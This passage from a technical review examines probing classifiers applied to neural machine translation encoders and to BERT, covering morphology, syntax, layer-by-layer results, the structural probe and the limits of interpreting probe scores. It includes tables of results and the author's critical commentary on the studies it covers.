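| German to English | 87.68 / 94.57 | 93.54 / 94.63 | 29.6 / 30.4 |
| French to English | none | 94.61 / 95.55 | 37.8 / 38.8 |
| Czech to English | none | 75.71 / 79.10 | 23.2 / 25.4 |

Character-based translation models gave higher probe accuracy than word-based ones in every comparison. For the Arabic-to-English model, using characters raised accuracy on full morphological tags from 67.66 to 81.66 percent, not far below the 84.1 percent of a dedicated tagger.

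Most of the difference between character-based and word-based systems comes from rare words. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew system, the probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 14.3 points higher overall with character-based states than with word-based ones, and 37.6 points higher on words absent from the training data. For frequent words there was almost no difference. A word-based system has no trained vector for a word it did not see in training, so the probe can use only the context.

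The errors fit this account. Arabic attaches its definite article to the noun as the prefix "Al-", and the probe often misclassified nouns with the article as nouns without it when it used word-based states, but hardly ever when it used character-based states. Character-based states also greatly improved accuracy on plural nouns, which Arabic usually marks with a suffix. Accuracy improved little on conjunctions and certain particles, which are common words with fixed forms.

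This also helps to explain why the advantage for Arabic-to-English is 13 points on gold tags but under 6 on automatic ones. The gold tags come from a collection of texts other than the TED talks. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, a journal article that extends the 2017 study, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) note that automatic tags reduce the mismatch between the two kinds of text and the number of unknown words. The 13-point advantage therefore depends on how many unknown words the test contains.

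It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from learning to translate. A probe could use "Al-" in any vector that preserves the beginning of the word. Measuring the effect of translation training would require the same comparison with an untrained character-based encoder, which the 2017 study did not include.

### Layers

To compare layers, Belinkov and colleagues trained separate probes on the input vectors (layer 0) and on the states of each encoder layer. These are the part-of-speech results for the models that translate into English, again with words first and characters second.

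| Source language | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91.1 / 92.0 | 93.6 / 95.2 | 93.5 / 94.6 |
| French | 92.1 / 92.9 | 95.1 / 95.9 | 94.6 / 95.6 |
| Czech | 76.3 / 78.3 | 77.0 / 79.1 | 75.7 / 80.6 |

A word-based vector at layer 0 is the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe on it can learn only one tag for each word. Such a probe still scores 91.1 percent for German. The context that layer 1 adds raises the score by 2.5 points for German and only 0.7 for Czech, so most of the score comes from the word's identity.

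Belinkov and colleagues concluded that layer 1 is better than layer 2 for word structure. The Czech character scores appear to be an exception, probably because the two figures are in the wrong order. In the earlier comparison of words and characters, all the automatic-tag scores for these three languages match layer 2 scores here except the Czech character score, 79.10, which matches layer 1. If the two Czech figures are swapped, the pattern holds throughout.

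However, the differences between the layers are small. For German words, the gap is about 0.1 points on 25,000 test words. By the McNemar calculation from the previous section, that would not be significant even if the two probes disagreed on only one word in a hundred. The stronger evidence is that most of the other comparisons differ in the same direction. For full German tags, accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.7 percent with words and from 91.2 to 90.5 percent with characters.

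Translation quality moved in the opposite direction, with two-layer Arabic-to-Hebrew translators scoring 1.11 BLEU points higher than one-layer ones on word inputs and 0.56 higher on character inputs. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers represent word structure while higher layers focus more on meaning. But the BLEU scores compare two different translators, whereas the probe scores compare two layers of the same translator. Adding a layer need not remove any morphological information from the system, since layer 1 is still there. The study also had no task about meaning, so it did not test whether higher layers focus more on it.

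### The target language

Belinkov and colleagues tested whether a translator learns more about Arabic morphology when it has to produce a language with rich morphology of its own. They trained translators on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. Contrary to what one might expect, Arabic states from the translator into English were best for predicting tags, followed by those from the translators into German and then Hebrew, although Hebrew's morphology most resembles that of Arabic.

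The BLEU scores had the same order, so perhaps the translator into English was simply the best trained. To check, the researchers trained an autoencoder of the same design on the Arabic sentences. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a very high BLEU score, yet its states were worse for predicting tags than those of the translators. The same happened with other source languages:

| Source language | Into English | Into Arabic | Into itself |
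|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93.5 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| Czech | 75.7 | 75.2 | 71.8 |

An autoencoder can copy a word without representing its part of speech, because copying requires only the word's identity. The autoencoder here has the same architecture and source text as the translation models, so a four-point difference on German is evidence that learning to translate, and not just training on German, affects what the probe can extract.

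The ranking of English above German and Hebrew is less certain. The journal article, which used more training data, describes the target language as having only a small effect, most visible when data are scarce. It also cites a conflicting result from *The Lazy Encoder* (Bisazza and Tump, 2018), which examined individual morphological features. That study found that the encoder captures such features only in context, and only to the extent that they transfer directly to the target words. If so, a target language that shares more features with the source should help, which is hard to reconcile with Hebrew coming last.

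The results for syntax give no clear ranking either. Chang and Rafferty trained translation models from English into six languages and predicted which kinds of phrase each source word belonged to. They found that the encoders learned similar source syntax whatever the target language.

### The decoder, before and after the correction

Belinkov and colleagues also probed the decoder. They reversed the translation direction so that, for instance, Arabic became the target language, and fed the decoder the correct Arabic words one at a time. They stored the decoder's state at each step and trained a probe on these states to predict the tags of the Arabic words.

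In the version published at the 2017 ACL conference, Belinkov and colleagues reported that the probe scored 89.62 percent on the encoder's Arabic states but only 43.93 percent on the decoder's. They concluded that the decoder learns very little about word structure and that attention greatly reduces how much it needs to learn. Removing attention raised the decoder's score to 50.38 percent, which seemed to confirm this.

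A revised version replaced these results. The table gives the accuracy on parts of speech in both versions.

| Decoder | ACL version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| English to Arabic | 43.93 | 86.71 |
| English to Arabic, no attention | 50.38 | 85.54 |
| English to Arabic, characters | 44.54 | 91.11 |
| English to German | 53.6 | 94.3 |
| English to Czech | 36.3 | 71.9 |
| German to English | 53.3 | 93.3 |
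| French to English | 54.1 | 94.4 |

The revision adds an experiment in which the probe predicts the tag of the *next* word from the decoder's state at the current word. The scores are 53.6, 36.3, 53.3, 54.1 and 43.9 percent, the same as the old ones for the corresponding translation models, so the original experiment had evidently mistakenly paired each state with the tag of the following word.

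The mistake is easy to make because the decoder's state after processing a word helps determine the next one, so one could reasonably attach either word's tag to that state. But the 46-point gap was between scores on two different tasks, since the encoder's probe had to tag a word the network had already received, while the decoder's probe had to tag one it had not yet received.

With matching tasks, the gap for Arabic shrinks to about three points, and Belinkov and colleagues now conclude that encoder and decoder states are of similar quality. Removing attention, which had earlier helped the decoder, now slightly lowers its score, contrary to their hypothesis that attention harms the decoder's representation of words. The journal article reports no consistent difference between encoders and decoders, and in several cases the decoder did better.

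The revision suggests that the next-word scores are poor because most of the prediction happens in the final softmax layer. That explanation is incomplete, since a softmax layer can only use information already in its input.

Without attention, probe accuracy on the encoder's Arabic states drops from 89.62 to 74.10 percent. This makes sense because attention gives the decoder direct access to the state at each source word. Without it, the decoder has to rely on the encoder's summary of the sentence, so training puts less pressure on each word's state to keep information about that word. But BLEU also fell from 24.69 to 11.88, so part of the drop in accuracy may be due to the model translating worse.

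The original account of the decoder had also prompted attempts to improve it. In a follow-up, *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder*, Dalvi and colleagues tried three ways of giving the decoder explicit morphological information during training. Translation improved by 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU points. A gain of that size is consistent with the decoder already representing a good deal of morphology.

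### From morphology to syntax and meaning

In the journal article, Belinkov and colleagues used logistic regression instead of a network with a hidden layer, and they studied encoders with up to four layers. They also increased the training data to about 2.5 million sentence pairs and ran some experiments on United Nations documents in six languages.

Four new tasks went beyond morphology. In supertagging, the probe assigns each word one of 1,272 labels for its syntactic role, such as a preposition that needs a noun phrase to its right. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the states of two words already known to be related, joined end to end, and predicts only their relation, such as verb and subject. A semantic version of this task uses relations such as the place of an action. In the last task, the probe predicts each word's semantic tag. These tags distinguish "this" from "that"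 and a person's name from a country's.

By then most translation models split words into pieces, so Belinkov and colleagues also compared ways of splitting them. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent character sequences and can divide "shooting" into "sho" and "oting". Morfessor, a program that looks for meaningful parts, divides it into "shoot" and "ing". The probe needs one vector per word, and for words with several pieces, using the hidden state at the last piece worked better than averaging the states of all the pieces.

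Character-based input again gave the best results for morphology, by up to 14 points over whole words. Morfessor came next, then byte-pair encoding. For syntax, word pieces beat characters. One reason could be that a character-based encoder has to use some of its layers to assemble words. The researchers therefore gave it an extra layer, which brought it level with Morfessor for Czech-to-English translation but not for the other pair they tested.

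The results by layer partly supported the 2017 suggestion. Morphology was still easiest to predict from layer 1, while syntactic relations were usually easiest to predict from layer 4. The higher layers helped most when related words were far apart. As the distance between the words grew, accuracy could fall by as much as 25 percent at low layers, but it fell by less than 5 percent at high layers. The gain for semantic tags was tiny. With Arabic as the target language, accuracy rose from 87.9 percent at layer 1 to 88.3 percent at layer 4. Probing studies of BERT later looked for the same ordering of layers.

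Joining the states of all layers gave better results than any single layer for both morphology and syntax. So although layer 1 is the best single layer for morphology, other layers contain information that layer 1 lacks or that a linear probe can't extract from it.

Belinkov and colleagues used untrained networks to test whether higher layers do better on syntax only because stacked recurrent layers mix more of the sentence into each state. Layer 1 of an untrained network gave higher accuracy than the word vectors alone, but accuracy dropped sharply with each further layer. In trained translators, accuracy kept rising, to about 88 percent at layer 4, compared with about 80 percent for an English autoencoder. Neither the architecture alone nor training on English text alone therefore explains the trained translators' results.

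The article also reports richer hidden states in translation models trained on several languages at once. Those models had about 10 million sentence pairs of training data, four times as many as the others, so the extra data may account for part of the improvement.

### Did the translators learn morphology?

The 2017 paper says that a probe's score measures how well the translator "learns features" relevant to the tagging task. The design does not support so strong a claim. The probe trains on hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled words, so it can learn which tag each word usually has from any vector that identifies the word, and this is much of what it needs for tagging.

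Readers can estimate how much of the score this accounts for from the journal article's baseline. The baseline gives every word its most frequent tag in the training data, and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall. For dependency labels, it uses the most frequent label for the pair of words. As a demanding reference, the last column gives the score of a linear probe on a network trained to do the tagging itself for morphology, and the best published result the article cites for supertags and semantic tags.

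| Task | Most frequent label | Probe on translator | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German parts of speech | 88.4 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| French full tags | 84.7 | 88.2 | 95.8 |
| Czech full tags | 70.4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| German dependency labels | 69.0 | 91.5 | none |
| English supertags | 72.1 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 93.4 | 95.2 |

With the translator's states, the probe scores 94 percent on German parts of speech, compared with 88.4 percent for a lookup table, and so avoids about half of the table's errors. On French full tags it scores 88.2 percent, higher than on Czech, but avoids less than a quarter of the table's errors. The evidence for syntax is stronger because the baseline leaves much more room for improvement and the untrained networks do not account for the gain.

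Comparing probe scores requires fewer assumptions than interpreting a single score. When the same kind of probe is trained on the same words and labels, and only the translator changes, whatever the probe can learn by itself it can learn in both conditions. The difference between a German translator and a German autoencoder is therefore better evidence than either score alone. The comparison between words and characters is slightly less clean, because spelling makes some tags easier to predict before any translation has been learned. The corrected decoder results show that even a very large difference can come from the labels. The 2017 figures are averages over test sets, not over repeated training of the same translator, so they don't show how much a half-point gap between layers would vary between training runs.

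## Probing BERT and the survey by Rogers and colleagues

In 2019 many researchers turned from translation systems to BERT, a transformer that Devlin and colleagues had released the year before. During training, BERT reads plain text with some tokens hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides. It also judges whether two sentences were adjacent in the original text. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. People who use BERT for a practical task usually fine-tune it, which means they continue training all its weights on that task, but probing studies mostly skip this step.

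### Edge probing

A vector for a whole sentence combines information from every word, so a probe's success doesn't show which words carried the information. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, therefore probed individual words and phrases. They put eight labelling tasks into one format, where each label applies to a span of words or a pair of spans. In "eat strawberry ice cream", for example, the spans are "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and the label is the second span's role as the thing eaten. They call the method edge probing because each label describes one edge in a graph of the sentence.

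The probe receives only the hidden states inside the spans and applies a learned linear map to each. It then uses its own attention weights to combine the mapped states into one vector per span, whatever the span's length. If there are two spans, the probe joins their vectors end to end. A small two-layer network turns the result into a separate probability for each possible label. Since the probe has no access to the other words, any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from these hidden states.

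The dataset supplies the correct spans, so the probe never has to find the phrases itself, and its scores aren't comparable with those of a full parser. The measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted labels that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct labels that the probe predicts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on the input vectors (layer 0), which contain no context. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for BERT-large and for ELMo, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM trained to predict neighbouring words. Each cell lists the baseline first and the full model second.

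| What the probe predicts | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 / 96.7 | 88.1 / 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 / 84.6 | 69.0 / 87.0 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 / 93.9 | 80.2 / 95.4 |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 / 95.6 | 91.8 / 96.5 |
| Semantic role | 74.1 / 90.1 | 76.5 / 92.3 |
| Coreference (do two phrases mean the same thing?) | 75.3 / 84.0 | 75.7 / 91.4 |
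| Coreference, deliberately hard pronouns | 54.3 / 53.5 | 53.0 / 61.4 |
| Properties of a role, first dataset | 80.1 / 84.8 | 79.6 / 85.8 |
| Properties of a role, second dataset | 82.1 / 83.1 | 81.6 / 84.1 |
| Relation between two things, such as cause and effect | 55.7 / 77.8 | 56.2 / 82.4 |

The properties of a role include, for instance, whether the person who pushes somebody is aware of doing so.

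Tenney and colleagues concluded that context improves the vectors mainly for syntax and much less for meaning. This fits ELMo, where context adds about 15 points for phrase types but only 1 to 5 for the properties of roles. It fits BERT-large less well, because context adds 15.7 points for ordinary coreference, slightly more than for grammatical relations. The researchers added the BERT results in a revision of the paper.

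The last row of the table may not be another exception, because many of its examples contain a revealing word such as "caused". When the researchers gave ELMo's baseline a list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70 percent of the gain on that task. The improvement on hard pronouns is also uncertain, because BERT-large scored in the mid-50s in some runs and in the high 60s in others.

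Tenney and colleagues ran two further controls, only on ELMo, to separate the effects of training from those of architecture, and the effects of local context from those of distant context. With random weights above the word vectors, ELMo still beat the baseline, but the trained weights accounted for over 70 percent of the total improvement. The other control added a layer to the baseline that combines each word with its neighbours. Including one neighbour on each side closed 72 percent of the gap to ELMo, and including two closed 79 percent. Because this layer learns from the task's labels, the result shows how well a probe can do with local context, but doesn't show that ELMo uses only local context. For grammatical relations, ELMo's F1 fell by only 7 points as the number of words between the two related words rose from zero to eight, whereas the local baselines' scores fell rapidly.

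### The order of tasks across layers

Edge probes worked better on a mixture of all BERT's layers than on the word vectors joined to the top layer. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used this mixture to locate each task in the network. For a model with L layers, the mixed state of token i is

h_i = γ Σ s_ℓ h_i^ℓ, summed over ℓ = 0, …, L

where h_i^ℓ is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ, the weights s_ℓ are positive and sum to one, and γ is a scaling factor. The probe learns the weights and the factor separately for each task. The average layer, Σ ℓ s_ℓ, then summarises where the probe got its information. The researchers call it the centre of gravity.

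The second measure uses a series of probes. The first has only the vectors at layer 0, the next has layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. If Δ_ℓ is the rise in F1 when the probe gains access to layer ℓ, the expected layer is

Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, summed over ℓ = 1, …, L

Suppose a probe on a three-layer model scores 80 at layer 0, then 90, 94 and 96 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The rises are 10, 4 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 16 = 1.5. The calculation ignores the 80 points scored at layer 0 and the 4 points that the probe never gains.

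On both measures, information about parts of speech appeared in the lowest layers of BERT-large, followed by phrase types, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference in increasingly higher layers. Older language software ran its components in much the same order, which explains the paper's title. BERT-base, which has half as many layers, showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative position in the network.

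The two measures give the same order but different locations. F1 rises mostly in layers 1 to 7, while the weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that most examples can be resolved early from shallow clues, while the difficult ones need higher layers. The position of named entities depends on the measure. The abstract lists them between parsing and semantic roles, but many examples are solved at layer 1, and the weights are only slightly greater in the high layers. Role properties and the relations in the table's last row have no clear location because their weights are nearly uniform.

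Individual sentences can depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes for low layers label "toronto" as a place. Once the probes identify it as the thing that someone "smoked", the label changes to an organisation, the sports team. Each layer's label comes from a separately trained probe, so the change shows only that a probe could extract something new from another layer, although the researchers describe it as the model revising an earlier decision.

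Because a cumulative probe also keeps its access to the lower layers, it can show where information first becomes available but not whether the higher layers retain it. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) accounted for this by training both a single-layer probe and a mixed one at every layer of a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT. Tenney and colleagues called their study exploratory and asked for tests on other encoders. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) did this with edge probes on several relatives of BERT and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

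### Linear probes on many tasks

A probe with a hidden layer and learned pooling can learn a fair amount of a task itself. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) instead used linear probes on each layer separately, for seventeen English tasks. In one task, the probe predicts whether an event happened. It has to distinguish "Jo didn't remember to leave", where Jo stayed, from "Jo didn't remember leaving", where Jo may well have left.

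For tasks about pairs of words, the probe receives both words' hidden states and their elementwise product, because a weighted sum of the two states alone could not capture interactions between them. To make negative examples for grammatical relations, Liu and colleagues kept the dependent word and replaced its true partner with a random word from the same sentence. This balances the two classes, but a word's true partner is often nearby, so distance alone may improve the probe's accuracy.

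The table gives results for the best layer of each model. GloVe is a set of fixed word vectors. The last column gives results for the best earlier system that did not use pretrained contextual vectors.

| Task | GloVe | ELMo | BERT-large | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supertags (detailed syntactic roles) | 71.6 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| Dividing a sentence into phrases | 62.3 | 90.0 | 93.6 | 95.8 |
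| Finding named entities | 53.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| Finding grammatical errors | 14.9 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| Role expressed by a preposition | 40.8 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| Whether an event happened | 49.7 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 77.1 |

A linear probe on BERT thus came close to specialised systems on several tasks and beat them on two of these six. It was weaker on named entities. Tenney and colleagues reported high entity scores, but their probe was given the words that made up each name.

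Liu and colleagues investigated the failures by changing the probe on ELMo. For grammatical errors, replacing the linear probe with a network with one hidden layer raised the score from 29.4 to 47.5, and an LSTM that also reads the preceding words' states scored only slightly higher, at 48.9. The vectors contained the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could use. For the label of a word's great-grandparent in the syntax tree, the hidden layer raised the score from 67.5 to 78.8, and an LSTM with about the same number of parameters raised it to 85.0. The researchers inferred that the pretrained vectors lack this information. However, it may be missing only from each word's own vector, while the vectors of several words together contain enough for an LSTM to work it out.

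In the recurrent versions of ELMo, the first layer above the word vectors gave the best results across the tasks. In transformers, the best layer varied from task to task and was usually near the middle. To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues tested how well each ELMo layer predicts neighbouring words, which is what ELMo was trained to do. In the recurrent versions, prediction kept improving towards the top, while the probe scores declined. The transformer version showed no steady trend, although its top layer was still the best at prediction. Layers that were good at the training task tended to be worse for probing. Liu and colleagues therefore doubted that higher layers exist to represent meaning, and thought it more likely that these layers hold some semantic information because it helps predict words.

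They also trained the same ELMo design on twelve tasks with one small corpus. Predicting neighbouring words gave the best average, 66.5, just ahead of two syntactic tasks at about 66.1. The ordinary ELMo, trained to predict words in a far larger corpus, reached 79.1. The amount of text therefore mattered much more than the choice among the best tasks.

### The structural probe

Edge probes and linear probes label one word or one pair of words at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether the hidden states of a sentence contain its whole syntax tree. In a dependency tree, the nodes are words, and edges connect words to the words they depend on. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one edge from "was", while "store"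 is four edges away even though it comes immediately before "was".

Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that makes the geometry of the hidden states match these distances. The probe's distance between words i and j is

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

that is, the squared length of the difference between their hidden states after multiplication by B. Training chooses B to minimise

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_(i,j) | d(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

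where s runs over the sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d is the distance in the tree. Dividing by |s|² prevents long sentences from dominating. B maps each state to 64 numbers in later studies that follow Hewitt and Manning's settings, so for BERT-large it has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 parameters.

Hewitt reports in a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, that squared distances worked considerably better than ordinary ones. There is a geometric reason to expect this. If a word has three dependents, each dependent is one edge from the word and two edges from the other dependents. For ordinary distances to match these edge counts, every two dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the word, which is impossible with three. For squared distances, the word can be at the origin and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that each dependent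 is at squared distance 1 from the word and 1 + 1 = 2 from the others. With one dimension per edge, the same construction works for any tree.

To get a tree from the predicted distances, one connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes using Prim's algorithm for this. The usual score is the share of true edges that this tree recovers. The distances do not show which of two connected words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that ‖Bh_i‖² matches a word's depth in the tree. The deeper of the two words is the dependent one.

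Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix, B, that would recover syntax trees from a model's word vectors. They found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, which were ELMo's word vectors before any context enters and two simple ways of adding context to those vectors without learning syntax. B learns from parsed sentences, so if it could supply the trees by itself, it should have succeeded on the baselines too.

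The probe's trees are approximate. In his post, Hewitt adds more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe on BERT-large keeps the subject and verb close, but it also attaches "the" to a verb, which no parser would do. The subject and verb mostly stay close even when the verb is wrongly plural, so the probe is probably not just matching words by grammatical number. Hewitt gives only a few examples and leaves a systematic test to later work.

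### What Rogers and colleagues concluded

Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, reviewed over 150 studies of BERT. These studies used probes, gap-filling tests in which BERT predicts a missing word, and analyses of attention weights. The survey reports no probe of its own, so each of its statements about BERT depends on the study it cites.

Rogers and colleagues concluded that BERT's hidden states contain a hierarchical syntactic structure something like a tree, as well as information about parts of speech, phrases and roles. The evidence from attention weights was weaker, since some parts of the attention mechanism follow particular grammatical relations but none contains the whole tree. The survey also describes a method by Wu and colleagues that uses no trained probe. They measured how much each word affects BERT's prediction of another and found some syntactic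 structure, though it did not closely resemble the trees that linguists draw. This suggests that probes trained on linguists' trees may make BERT's syntax look more conventional than it is.

Semantics had received less study than syntax. Rogers and colleagues accepted the edge-probing evidence that BERT encodes entity types, relations and semantic roles. They also cited a gap-filling test by Ettinger in which BERT scored "to tip a chef" higher than "to tip a robin", although "to tip a waiter" scored highest. BERT handled numbers poorly, partly because its tokenizer can split similar numbers into quite different pieces.

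Rogers and colleagues found wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers. Hewitt and Manning's probe, for instance, worked best at layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and 14 to 19 of BERT-large. Word order was clearest in the lower layers, and the last layers were the most specialised for predicting hidden words. But the evidence on simpler syntax conflicted. Tenney and colleagues placed basic syntax in the early layers, while Liu and colleagues' probes did best on parts of speech and phrase boundaries in the middle layers. The studies used different tasks and different measures. Accuracy on a task can rise mostly in the first few layers and still peak in a middle layer.

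Rogers and colleagues were also sceptical of Jawahar and colleagues' claim that BERT's lower layers capture surface features, its middle layers syntax and its top layers semantics. Performance peaked at the last layer on only one of that study's semantic tasks, while on three others it peaked around the middle and then declined considerably.

### The evidence against

Rogers and colleagues contrasted the successful probes with Ettinger's finding that BERT handles negation badly and is insensitive to malformed input. They reported that BERT's predictions stayed the same when she shuffled the words, cut sentences short, or removed subjects and objects. They thought this could mean either that BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or that BERT does not need it for these tasks. They favoured the second explanation because other researchers had found that extra training on parsing made little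 difference to BERT's later performance.

Unchanged predictions can't show that the hidden states lack syntactic information, since a model may contain information it doesn't use to fill a given gap. In other gap-filling tests in the survey, BERT appeared to use syntactic information. Its predictions kept the verb in agreement with the subject even in meaningless sentences and when distracting clauses separated the two.

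In a second contrast, Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the names in a coreference task, which changed 85 percent of BERT's predictions, according to the survey. Rogers and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT has no general notion of a named entity, despite its high probe scores. Those scores are less surprising given the edge-probing baseline, where fixed vectors for the words in a name already give an F1 of 91.8. A probe can do well by learning little more than which names are places and which are companies.

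### Five methods, one phenomenon

If methods disagree, the choice of method may determine the conclusion. To find out how much they disagree, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, applied five of them to a single rule of English. The rule is that words like "any" and "ever" must be within the scope of a licensor, such as a negation or a question word. "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery" is acceptable. It becomes unacceptable if "ever" moves before "wonder", outside the scope of "whether", or if "say that" replaces "wonder whether".

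A program generated 136,000 sentences for nine kinds of licensor. Most came in sets of eight that combine three yes-or-no features: whether the licensor is present, whether "any" or "ever" is present, and whether that word is in the right position for scope. A harmless substitute such as "often" replaces any missing item. Each set contains five minimal pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence.

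| Method | What counts as success | Result for BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability judgment | Judging single sentences correctly | Correlation with the labels of 1.0 after training on the same kind of licensor. On an untrained kind, above 0.9 for conditionals and "not", but 0.58 for simple questions |
| Strict minimal pairs | Judging both sentences of a pair correctly | Nearly perfect when the pair differs in "any" or "ever", lower for licensor and scope |
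| Lenient minimal pairs | Giving the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect for all three features |
| Gap filling | Giving the acceptable word the higher probability | 76 to 93 percent for "any" and "ever", much more variable for licensors |
| Probe | Predicting each feature from the hidden states | Near the maximum for the presence of a licensor, inconsistent for scope |

On the lenient test alone, BERT would appear to have mastered the rule. But a classifier that gives the good sentence a score of 0.9 and the bad one 0.7 passes that test even though it has accepted both, and it fails the strict test. Warstadt and colleagues trained BERT further on labelled sentences for these two tests and the acceptability judgments, so the results include what it learned from those sentences. They used BERT without this further training for gap filling.

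This probe also needs a baseline, because fixed word vectors with no word order detected licensors almost perfectly too. Success on that feature is therefore not evidence of syntactic knowledge. Scope depends on word order, and BERT detected it better than the fixed vectors did, but unevenly.

The data explain part of the variation. Human raters agreed with 82.8 percent of the labels overall, but by majority vote they accepted only 55 percent of the sentences with quantifiers such as "every" that were labelled acceptable. BERT also scored low on quantifiers when filling gaps with licensors, so some of those errors may come from doubtful sentences.

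### The survey's section on limits

Rogers and colleagues devote a section to the limits of probing. They repeat a warning from Tenney and colleagues that a probe's failure does not show that the model lacks the information, nor does its success show that the model uses it. They also ask how complex a probe may be before its score reflects the probe more than the original model. For example, in Liu and colleagues' experiments with ELMo, the score for detecting grammatical errors rose by 18 points when only the probe changed.

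The survey cites the five-method study as evidence that one test is not enough. Which model does better can also depend on the method. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, did worse than BERT with one way of extracting trees and better with another. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) applied edge probing to several systems of labels and found that the linguistic theory behind the labels also affects the results.

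Rogers and colleagues recommend more research into what BERT relies on when it makes a prediction. They give amnesic probing as an example, which removes a property from the hidden states and measures the effect on the output. They also mention information-theoretic methods, including description length, which measure how easily a probe can extract a property.

### Holmes and probes of newer models

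The survey noted that researchers had no comprehensive tests of linguistic competence. Waldis and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with Holmes, a benchmark that probes the hidden states of language models of different designs and sizes. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) uses FlashHolmes, a shorter version with about 200 datasets for 66 tasks. The datasets cover morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning, and include BLiMP's sentence pairs and some of Conneau and colleagues' tasks. The 2026 study applies them to small models, large ones and compressed copies. Syntax and semantics together make up over two thirds of the datasets, so an unweighted average would mostly reflect those two.

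Waldis and colleagues also compared the models' results on Holmes with those on practical tasks. According to *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), they found a strong correlation between morphology and reasoning. Such a correlation can arise simply because better-trained models are better at both.

Researchers still use the structural probe on current models. It leaves out the type and direction of each relation, which *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) identifies as its main gap. The polar probe fills this gap by predicting a labelled, directed tree, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies both probes to large language models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits a separate structural probe at each stage of the network and scores 42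 kinds of relation individually. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a probe for every layer on ordinary parsed text, then applies it to contrastive data by comparing its distances between corresponding words in matched sentences with different kinds of clause.

These designs can show at which layers a newer model's syntax is easiest to extract. Testing the order that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT would also require measuring parts of speech, semantic roles and coreference, because their claim is about where syntax falls relative to these, and the structural probe measures only syntax.

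## What a high probe score measures

A probe that labels 97 percent of words correctly has drawn on both the hidden states and its own labelled training examples, and the score does not show how much each contributed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares the original model with a camera. An engineer can train a neural network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but that does not mean the camera has learned to recognise them. Similarly, a large probe with enough labelled examples could learn parts of speech from any vectors that preserve the words of a sentence, whether or not the original model distinguishes nouns from verbs.

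### Untrained networks

One check, which Conneau and colleagues also used, is to probe an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, which compares LSTMs trained to predict words, translate English into German, reproduce the input sentence, or predict an adjacent sentence. Their untrained baseline was an LSTM with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1 and bias terms set to zero.

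Zhang and Bowman's probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It assigned each word of *Wall Street Journal* text one of 45 parts of speech or one of 1,327 supertags (detailed syntactic roles). They trained the probe on all the labelled training sentences, then on 10 percent, then on 1 percent. The whole dataset has about 50,000 sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent for the better LSTM layer of each network. The trained networks all used five million sentences or sentence pairs as training data.

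| Hidden states | Parts of speech (all / 10% / 1%) | Supertags (all / 10% / 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 / 88.6 / 81.8 | 71.6 / 68.3 / 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 / 90.5 / 74.5 | 85.4 / 77.0 / 60.9 |
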